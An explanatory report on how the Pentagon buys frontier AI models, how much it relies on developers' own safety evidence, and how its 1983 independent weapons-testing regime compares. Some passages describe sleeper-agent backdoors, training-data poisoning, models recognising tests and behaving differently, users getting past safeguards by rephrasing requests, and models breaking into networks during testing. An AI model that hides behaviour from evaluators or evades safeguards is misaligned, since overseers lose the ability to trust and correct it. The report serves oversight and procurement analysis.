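# How the Pentagon relies on AI developers' own safety evidence, and what its contracts let it check

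## What a defense buyer needs to know about a frontier model

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A single model can write software, summarize documents, answer technical questions and carry out a series of actions on a computer. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) buys these models, or access to them, from their developers, the companies that train them. In 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the money went to widely available commercial technology rather than to custom research by defense contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise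 genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's and xAI's products had joined Google's in the department's generative AI portal.

The developers know far more about these models than the Pentagon does, because they ran the training, hold the results of their own tests, and decide what to publish. Economists call this gap between seller and buyer an information asymmetry. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it plans to close it. Asked about vetting before the 2025 awards, a defense official said that the department would assess risks during prototyping and declined to add more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led one of the CDAO's predecessors, told the outlet that confidence in a model for operational use requires both the companies' own test results and a government able to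 run tests itself.

### How developers build and deliver a model

Developers and their contractors first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. The developer then trains a model on this data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths, and an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes a mistake in training. This first round, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The weights contain what the model has learned, and whoever holds them can run, alter and inspect it. At this point the developer controls them, even if it rented the chips from another company.

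Developers then turn the raw model into a usable one through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Each round changes the weights, so a test result strictly applies only to the version tested. The buyer normally takes no part in the training or testing.

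Users interact with a system that includes more than the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The developer may add a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's request. It also adds safeguards to limit what the deployed model will do: trained refusals, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and monitoring of use. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards at several stages, so that the failure of one does less damage. Users can still sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A developer may also alter a model for government users, and this custom government model may behave differently from the public one.

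How a model is delivered determines who holds its weights. Some developers release the weights for download, so a buyer can run its own copy. For the most capable models, the buyer more often gets access through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send inputs to a model that someone else runs and receive the outputs, but not see inside the model. Asked about the Pentagon work, an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights." When a cloud company runs the model, a working copy of the weights has to be on that company's machines, but this gives the Pentagon no right to open it. The model may also change after delivery, since developers often fine-tune it again or change the software around it in response to problems in use.

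At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A buyer with API access can also run its own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, compares this to crash-testing a car, and compares having the model's weights to being able to inspect every component as well. A buyer with weight-level access can inspect or retrain the model itself, whether or not it keeps a copy. Other arrangements fall between the two, such as permission to fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds access to documents, code, data and internal test findings from the development process, which requires no contact with the model. A buyer could in principle negotiate for that even if the developer refuses to share the weights.

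### Three questions, and what ordinary use can answer

A buyer can learn a good deal about whether a model can do a task through ordinary use. An officer can run the code it writes or compare its summary with the original. Buyers may even learn more this way than from formal tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real settings that arises partly because many tests are narrow or out of date, and partly because some models have seen the questions during training.

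The Pentagon has looked for better tests of this kind. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a March 2026 call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms. The unit wanted a "harness", a common testing framework into which the government could plug any developer's model. The harness would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, simulate degraded networks, and run hostile prompts automatically. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the government wanted benchmarks that developers could not easily game, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. The call for proposals does not show whether the Pentagon now has the harness or the benchmarks.

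Even on this question, a buyer can learn only so much from using a model. Models sometimes fabricate information, and a false sentence in a summary looks much like a true one, so someone who reads the summary instead of the original may never notice. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, warned in DefenseScoop that small errors in administrative work could build up and affect intelligence or operational decisions.

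A defense buyer needs to know whether the model will behave as intended when no one checks. A clean record is much weaker evidence here, because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model fails with probability *p* at each use, independently of every other use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A thousand uses without a failure are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures over a million uses.

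The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, which an adversary would try to prevent. Khlaaf mentions "sleeper agents" (hidden behaviors that appear only under specific conditions) and the deliberate poisoning of training data taken from the web. Months of routine office work might never trigger such behavior. Deliberate testing can search for it, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in service for a model than for a truck.

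A defense buyer needs to know whether the delivered model is the one that was tested. The interface looks the same to users even if the developer has changed the weights, system prompt or filters. In 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which Khlaaf attributes to a new system prompt from xAI's own team. Users noticed quickly because the results were grotesque. They would be much less likely to notice a slight bias in how a model ranked threats or summarized a foreign government's intentions.

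Someone with both sets of weights could compare them, for instance by computing a digital fingerprint of each file. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights are the same, though the prompt and filters would need a separate check. A buyer with only API access can repeat old tests and look for differences, but similar answers do not prove that the model is the same.

### Search, experience and credence

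Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, which the buyer can judge only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, mention dolphin-friendly fishing as an example. A buyer who eats the tuna learns how it tastes but not how the crew caught it.

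So one product can have qualities of several kinds, and a frontier model does.

| Aspect of the model | When the buyer can judge it | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Price, usage limits, published test scores | Before purchase | Search |
| Speed, ease of use, help with routine staff work | After a period of use | Experience |
| Accuracy on work that users can check | After use, if someone does check | Experience |
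| Accuracy on work that nobody can readily check | Often never | Credence |
| Conduct in rare or hostile conditions | Often never, from use alone | Credence |
| Match between the tested and delivered versions | Never reliably, from use alone | Credence |
| Thoroughness of the developer's safety tests | Only with access to test records or a repeat of the tests | Credence |

Published test scores fall into more than one of the table's categories. A buyer can read a score before signing a contract, but learns whether it predicts performance at a military headquarters only by using the model (experience), and even then cannot easily tell whether the developer ran the test properly (credence).

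The buyer can still learn more. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens by advising drivers to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the trunk. The customer then knows that the mechanic changed it, and a customer who understands cars can also see whether it was broken. Raw test records or weight-level access could give the Pentagon a similar check, provided that it had staff who knew how to interpret what they found.

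Competition between sellers may be a poor substitute for requiring them to provide sufficient quality. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which sellers knew what quality each buyer needed and buyers did not. The researchers varied whether sellers had to provide sufficient quality (liability), whether they had to charge for the quality they provided (verifiability), whether buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether buyers could choose among sellers (competition). In theory, either liability or verifiability should have made the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, verifiability had at best a minor one, and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often provided insufficient quality.

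The experiment is only loosely comparable to defense buying. Its buyers learned from their payoffs whether the quality had been sufficient, and the Pentagon cannot count on finding that out. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that competition alone will lead four rival developers to test their models adequately.

### Who buys, builds, hosts and tests

The CDAO is the military's central office for AI and the buyer under the 2025 agreements. The Pentagon's test office, formally the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing, in which real users try a system under realistic conditions before it is widely fielded. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the department had recently halved this office's size. The developers train the models, test them and write the system cards. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run models for government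 users on computers that meet the rules for sensitive information. Google is both a developer and a cloud company.

Two civilian government institutes also test frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI entered agreements in May 2026 that allow testing in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported.

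By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards. These versions help show what a model can do, but they show less about how the system a soldier uses will behave, because that system has its safeguards in place or has a different set made for government.

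A test result that reaches the Pentagon can thus come from several places and mean quite different things. Four questions help to establish its worth:

- Who tested the model? A developer knows its product best and also has the most to gain from a favorable result.
- With what access? API access, weight-level access and access to internal records expose different faults, and a tester can vouch only for the version it received.
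- Who paid? A tester that depends on the seller for its next job has a reason to be lenient.
- Who saw the results? A finding that stays with the developer, or reaches CAISI but not the CDAO, cannot affect what the Pentagon buys or how it uses it.

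## Why Congress took weapons testing out of contractors' hands in 1983

During the 1960s the US military services tested their own new weapons, and the people developing a weapon often ran or shaped its tests. A program office, the military team that manages a weapon's development and purchase, decided much of what to measure and reported the results to its superiors. The contractor supplied engineers, spare parts and sometimes the data. If the weapon failed, the contractor could lose its production orders and the program office could lose its budget, so both had reason to want it to pass.

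The M16 rifle was the best-known failure of the period. It jammed in Vietnam, partly because the Army had changed the gunpowder in its cartridges after early trials. Soldiers fought with a different combination of rifle and ammunition from the one that had done well in those trials.

In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outside advisers led by the insurance executive Gilbert Fitzhugh, criticized the Pentagon's operational testing and recommended a separate agency for it. The Pentagon adopted part of the idea. The services gave operational tests to agencies outside their development commands, and the Secretary of Defense's staff gained a deputy director for testing. But that deputy reported to the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, whose main job was to get weapons developed.

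In 1983, after scandals that included the M16 and failed tests of the Sergeant York air-defense gun, the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Pentagon officials had opposed the office, arguing that the services already had independent testers and that another layer of review would slow programs down. The law took effect in November 1983, but the first director, John Krings, a former McDonnell Douglas test pilot, did not start work until 1985.

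Under the 1983 act, the services needed the director's written approval of the test plan before they could begin operational testing of a major program, and the Pentagon could not decide on full production until the director had reported to the Secretary and to Congress. The act mainly took the final judgment away from the program offices. Congress did not ban contractors' employees from taking part in these tests until 1986, in the law that followed the dispute over the Bradley vehicle.

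### The Sergeant York

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to travel with its tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To save time, it asked for a gun built largely from existing parts. Ford Aerospace put two 40-millimeter guns on an old tank chassis and adapted the F-16 fighter's radar. In 1980 Ford's prototype competed against one from General Dynamics in a firing trial at Fort Bliss, Texas. The Army chose Ford in 1981, although the press reported that the General Dynamics gun had hit more targets. It ordered production guns in 1982, before ordinary crews had tried the weapon in realistic conditions.

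Each part had worked elsewhere, but combining them caused problems. The radar had particular difficulty because it had to distinguish helicopters hovering close to the ground from trees and buildings that also reflected its signal.

Some of the most famous stories about the gun come from critics and the press, and they are hard to verify. In one, the guns swung toward a stand full of visiting officers at a 1982 demonstration. In another, the radar locked on to a latrine's exhaust fan. Critics also accused the Army of blowing up drones from the ground to make it look as if the gun had shot them down. The Army answered that range officers had destroyed damaged drones for safety.

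Even without these stories, new tests in the spring of 1985 gave Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reason to cancel the gun. He had held back further orders until the Army ran them, with mock battles in California and live firing in New Mexico. Krings, who was outside the Army's chain of command, reviewed the results. The gun improved on the Army's older Vulcan in some respects, but it did not adequately protect the troops around it in the mock battles and was out of service too often. Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, saying the improvement was not worth the further cost.

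The tests were not the only reason. Soviet helicopters were acquiring missiles that could outrange the gun, so the gun might have been a poor purchase even if it had met its specification. Krings had also been in his job for only a few months, and Congress and the press had attacked the program for years. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of realistic testing before production than for the value of the test office. If the Army had run the 1985 tests before 1982, it would have had much less money at stake when it saw the results.

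### The Bradley

The Bradley carries infantry into battle alongside tanks and has a hull made largely of aluminum. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Secretary of Defense's staff, and the Army's ballistics laboratory disagreed about how to test what happens to the soldiers inside when an antitank weapon hits. Burton wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The laboratory preferred to start with shots at parts of the vehicle and at vehicles without their full load, and to use the measurements in computer models of combat damage.

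The laboratory reasonably argued that a loaded vehicle that burns out yields one expensive result and destroys much of the evidence about what happened inside. Burton replied that the models could not predict how fire, exploding ammunition and fragments would act together, and that a test without fuel or ammunition left out what was most likely to kill the crew.

Burton later wrote in his memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), that the Army had rigged early tests, for example by filling fuel tanks with water, and had tried to get rid of him by having him transferred. The Army denied trying to hide the Bradley's weaknesses. A 1998 television comedy based on the book added comic scenes, and many people know the dispute only from the film. No one disputes that the Army eventually fired at fully loaded Bradleys and gave later versions more armor and liners to catch fragments.

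Congress sided with Burton on the main question. The live-fire law it passed in October 1986 requires realistic tests before full production, on vehicles "configured for combat", which it defines as loaded with all the dangerous materials they would normally carry, including fuel and explosives. The law also requires testers to put the primary emphasis on casualties among the users. The Secretary can waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead.

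### What the current law requires

Three sections of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, now govern this testing. Section 139 sets up the office. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director advises the Secretary of Defense and is independent of all acquisition officials. Until 1993 the law also had the director report to the Secretary "directly, without intervening review or approval". Congress removed that sentence, and the next year it gave the director the right to share views with the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval.

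Section 139 also gives the director access to all records and data "in the Department of Defense" that the director considers necessary. The department may hold a great deal of test data on a weapon developed under a military contract, but the section gives the director no right to the records that a frontier model's developer keeps.

Under section 4171, a covered program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches of a weapon, until operational testing is complete. The director then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive this report exactly as the Secretary received it, so Pentagon officials cannot soften it first, though the Secretary may attach comments. If the Pentagon puts a program into use before the decision on full production, the director's report is due only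 "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

The same section of the U.S. Code bars anyone employed by the system's contractor from being involved in conducting the operational test. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing for the government. The director may not hire such a company as an adviser on the test without a written waiver, which the Pentagon's inspector general reviews. The government pays for the test out of its funds for the weapon.

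The ban on contractor personnel exempts them to the extent that the Secretary plans for them to operate, maintain and support the system in combat. Section 4172, the live-fire law, covers vehicles and weapons with features that protect their users, along with large munitions and missile programs. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the ban began in this law and moved to its present place in 1989.

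### Whether a prototype agreement for an AI model would count

The rules on full production apply to major defense acquisition programs, which Congress defined largely by cost. For decades the threshold for research and development was more than $300 million in 1990 dollars. Each of the 2025 agreements with AI developers has a ceiling of $200 million. Whatever a program's size, the mandatory testing rule and the ban on contractor personnel apply only if it involves buying a weapon system. A general-purpose model that drafts memos and summarizes reports does not obviously qualify, though a targeting system built around the same model might.

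Section 139 lets the director designate a smaller acquisition program as a major one, which would bring it under section 4171's rules on test plans and reports. The ban on contractor personnel uses a narrower definition that leaves out designated programs, so the developer's employees could still take part after designation alone. Pentagon lawyers could also argue that a prototype agreement is not yet an acquisition program, or that office software falls outside the definition of operational testing because it is not equipment "for use in combat".

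Even a designated model would fit the rules badly, because the director's strongest power is to hold up the move from low-rate to full production, and software has no production line. Once a model is running on a government network, the Pentagon can give it to another hundred thousand users by opening accounts. Congress would have to tie the report to some other event, such as the first use in military operations or a set number of users.

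Under the law, an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not satisfy the testing requirement. That rule would transfer well to AI. A defense official could not meet the requirement by reading a system card, however thorough the developer's tests had been. Someone would have to try the model with military users in realistic conditions.

As the text stands, a prototype agreement for a frontier model does not by itself trigger the 1983 system. Khlaaf acknowledged to DefenseScoop that some experimental and research contracts might not require testing, but she argued that these agreements needed it anyway because the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges.

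Congress has begun to adapt weapons testing to software. A defense act of December 2025 created an alternative testing pathway, which the director must use for three efforts if the Pentagon manages them as software programs. Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lists them as the command system for homeland missile defense, a network for coordinating weapons fire and the modernization of military encryption.

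### The 2025 cut

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the office seven days to notify the civilians it would not keep and ended its use of contractors' staff within the same week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

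The size of the staff cut depends on who is counted. In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defense official put it at more than 50% of a staff of 94. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorized civilian posts, some of them vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives both the authorized and the filled posts.

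| What is counted | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, in the Pentagon's count | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 45 (30 civilian, 15 military) |
| Authorized civilian posts, in GAO's count | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30, later 45 |
| Programs on the office's oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The end of one support contract also disrupted staff access to test data for about two months.

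Much of this evidence comes from the office's own staff, who have an interest in the office's size. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that the auditors had pointed to a risk but not confirmed any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. Some programs left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

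Two details are relevant to AI. The reorganization abolished the unit that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Staff told GAO that the services could use that route to avoid some required tests. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are also in danger when useful equipment arrives late.

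Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, also Democrats, warned in October 2025 that the cut put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk.

Congress responded in the defense act of December 2025 but did not restore the lost posts. The Secretary must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until September 30, 2027, the Secretary must also send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before shrinking any of seven testing activities, including the Cyber Assessment Program. Separately, Congress told the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganization had affected its testing. The office had not reported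 by May 2026.

On July 30, 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of US weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The next month, Warren and Norcross objected that the law requires an unclassified report. In the U.S. Code, section 139 does require the director to give Congress a version with no restrictions on its circulation, but it does not mention a website. Congress can therefore still receive the findings while the public, including outside experts who might spot an error, cannot read them.

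### Where the comparison with frontier models holds

An AI developer wants its model to pass, just as Ford Aerospace wanted the Sergeant York to pass. The officials who choose a model can also come to want it to pass, as the Army did with the Sergeant York after ordering production guns. Congress made the director independent of the Pentagon's acquisition officials for this reason. Having the CDAO check the developers' claims itself would not be enough either, because the CDAO has an interest in showing that its own agreements worked.

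The Bradley dispute also has a close parallel in AI testing. A developer that tests a model without the tools, documents and hostile inputs present in military use may get clean, repeatable measurements, but its tests leave out some of the most likely causes of failure.

The comparison is weaker for updates. A gun changes slowly, and the live-fire law already requires new tests when an upgrade is likely to affect survivability or lethality significantly. Nobody can stage months of mock battles each time a developer changes a model or its safeguards. A workable rule would need quick automatic tests for every update and a longer trial for large ones. The Pentagon is not well prepared for repeated testing, even of weapons. In December 2025 GAO recommended that it revise its test policies to require repeated testing during development, earlier involvement of testers and continuing input from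 users. By August 2026 the department had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

The Pentagon has less leverage over a commercial AI developer than it had over the Sergeant York's maker. The Army paid for the Sergeant York's development and was its main customer, so Weinberger could end the program by refusing to buy more. An AI developer with many other customers can refuse a demand for access and keep selling its model. Those customers find faults that a military test would miss, but few of them work under attack or on degraded networks, and none has to report those faults to the Pentagon.

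It is also harder to define a passing result for a general-purpose product. Testers could ask whether the Sergeant York protected tanks from helicopters, but no equivalent question covers a model that writes code in one office and summarizes intelligence in another. The Pentagon would have to test each important use, because a pass in one would be weak evidence of how the model performs in another.

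The rule excluding contractors from testing would need rewriting for AI. It makes an exception for contractors' employees who will also operate and support the system in combat. For a weapon, this exception keeps the test realistic. But when the military uses a model through an API and the developer runs it, the developer's staff are always part of the operation, so the exception could allow most of what the rule was meant to forbid. A version for AI could let those employees keep the model running but bar them from choosing the test questions, scoring the answers or changing the model during the test.

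## The four 2025 agreements and what their released texts say

The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and its agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Until September 2026, the public knew little about the terms except that each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. That month, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet had sued for under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages include the original agreements and later amendments, but the government blacked out large parts of them.

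In the passages The Intercept quotes, the four developers agree to supply the Pentagon with AI and to advise it on AI. Those passages contain much less about how the Pentagon would check what the developers tell it.

### Money and legal form

The Pentagon valued the OpenAI agreement at $200 million but initially legally committed only $1,999,998. Both figures appear in the award notice in *HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. *HQ08832590015*, another entry, shows the same two sums for an award to AIQ Phase LLC. If the other two agreements began the same way, the Pentagon initially committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

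Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the OpenAI award, which was due to end in July 2026, with other large technology contracts, which often run for years and guarantee only a small part of the headline sum. The later record makes the award look more like those contracts. By March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had moved the end date to June 2027 and raised the agreement's potential value by one dollar, but had still obligated about $2 million in total. OpenAI could have received more, since money for later work may have come through another agreement or may not have been entered in the database.

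The sums also affect how much the Pentagon can demand. OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion at the time, so the $200 million ceiling was 2% of that and the first payment of $2 million about 0.02%. A developer of that size is unlikely to open its records for $2 million, but it might for the business that could follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was structured to lead into a possible production agreement (*Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*).

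In its notices for OpenAI and AIQ Phase, the Pentagon called each agreement a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". DefenseScoop instead called the four agreements indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders work as it needs it, up to a maximum. The notices are better evidence because they come from the buyer. DefenseScoop's mistake is understandable, since both forms can combine a high maximum value with a small first payment.

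Other transaction agreements lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. The two sides negotiate many terms that the rulebook would otherwise supply, so the Pentagon's right to check a model depends heavily on what its negotiators asked for. These agreements are also harder for outsiders to track because, as Poulson notes, they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site.

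xAI is the most likely developer behind AIQ Phase LLC, but this is an inference, because neither database names a parent company. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) dates the award to July 14, the day CDAO (2025) announced Anthropic, Google and xAI as its new partners, so the company almost certainly acts for one of the three. Its San Francisco address does not settle which one, because Anthropic has its headquarters there. The evidence for xAI is that it launched its government business that same day, whereas Google already had a unit for government sales, Google Public Sector, and Anthropic had worked with federal customers for more than a year.

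### The tasks, and what each side gains

The developers first had to find uses for their models. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and could include all of the company's services. OpenAI gave examples, including health care for service members and their families, data on weapons programs and purchases, and cyber defense. Anthropic likewise said that it would work directly with the department to identify where frontier AI could help most. The Pentagon gets advice from people who know what the models can do, while the developer learns what the military needs before there is a production contract to compete for and can steer officials toward what its own model does well. The CDAO presented the companies' early look at military needs as a benefit, saying that the awards would help them "understand and address critical national security needs".

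All four developers also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and their engineers and policy experts were to join officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Officials who have never managed a frontier AI system can learn a lot from these exercises. The developers gain influence over the Pentagon's policies for buying and supervising their products.

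All four agreements include an information-sharing provision, under which the developers brief the Pentagon on model performance, current and likely uses, and where the technology is heading. Google was also to report, in classified and unclassified briefings, on how adversaries use AI. In return, the Pentagon may give the developers briefings on military missions and threats, its plans for adopting AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases".

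Those datasets could be useful to a developer, which otherwise knows little about military work. But if a developer trains a model on the questions the Pentagon later uses to test it, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. The Pentagon could avoid this by sharing one set of questions and keeping another secret for its tests. The Intercept does not report whether the agreements require that.

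The developer chooses what to present in a performance briefing, so officials cannot see the failed runs or tests it leaves out unless the Pentagon has a separate right to the records.

#### Risk forecasting

The agreements also scheduled the developers for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict dangers from future models. According to the contracts, developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" that can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

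The Pentagon has good reason to ask for these forecasts, because a developer knows what it is training now, while an outside tester has to wait until someone hands over a model. But the clause covers the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", which the Pentagon does not yet have. An intelligence officer can't learn from a forecast about next year's model whether this year's model invents details in its summaries. The forecast is also hard to check, because the developer holds the evidence for it.

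Khlaaf told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. She said that the developers' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. A developer that convinces defense officials that a rival country's AI is the main danger also gives them a reason to buy more AI.

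She questioned whether the developers were fit to help build safeguards at all, citing disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents support her doubts about the developers' competence, but the fact that the companies disclosed them counts against the idea that developers report only the risks that suit them.

Khlaaf proposes independent assessment. The Pentagon could adopt this and still use developers' forecasts, which draw on information that only the developers have. If a developer predicted that its next model would be much better at finding flaws in software, for example, the Pentagon could have CAISI test that ability when the model arrived. It could also keep a record of which forecasts came true.

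#### Prototypes, testing and engineers in the field

Most of the announcements focused on prototypes. The developers agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The CDAO especially wanted "agentic" tools, which carry out a series of actions instead of only producing text. In Breaking Defense's example of planning a vacation, a generative model suggests a hotel, while an agent books it with your credit card. Errors matter more with an agent because it may have acted on them before anyone reads the output.

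DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reports that Google said it would provide its specialized chips for training models, its software for building agents, and access to its data centers in the continental United States. The contracts with all four developers mention "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This work gives the Pentagon working tools suited to its needs. It also gives the developers practice with military problems and, if the tools succeed, a strong position when the Pentagon buys in quantity.

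Refining a model can also put the Pentagon's data at risk. Khlaaf warned in DefenseScoop that if a model is fine-tuned on critical military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by studying its outputs. An agreement would therefore need to specify which data may be used for training and who may use the resulting model.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" listed among OpenAI's deliverables in a document from its agreement. The document also contains a disputed clause about how rarely the models should refuse requests, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was only a draft. An amendment signed on February 27, 2026, has the same testing heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

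The heading lists testing and refinement as a single task for OpenAI. This helps improve the product, since the engineers who find a fault can fix it at once. But it would be a poor way to decide whether the product is good enough, because OpenAI would be judging its own repairs. Military staff may take part in the tests or be able to veto the result, but that isn't clear from the heading.

The February amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the company's system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that direct operations in the field. The engineers may see how people use the model there and where it fails, which is some of the best evidence about its safety in service. If they report what they see only to OpenAI, the company will know more than the CDAO does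 about the Pentagon's experience with the model.

### What the texts leave open

Five rights would do the most to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on the developers' own safety claims. The table compares these rights with what The Intercept reports from the documents.

| What the buyer would want | What The Intercept reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Nothing | Whether any developer allows weight-level access |
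| Details of training | Nothing | Whether the Pentagon may ask what data a model learned from |
| Evaluation results | Briefings on model performance, from all four developers | Whether these include full results and failed tests |
| Notice of incidents | Nothing | Whether a developer must report a fault or security breach, and how quickly |
| A right to run its own tests | A testing task for OpenAI's models, with the later text blacked out | Who runs the tests, on which version, and who sees the results |

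Where the table has "nothing", the right may still exist. The Intercept's articles quote selected passages from hundreds of pages. The government also removed the descriptions of deliverables it added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Either reason might cover terms on weights or security incidents.

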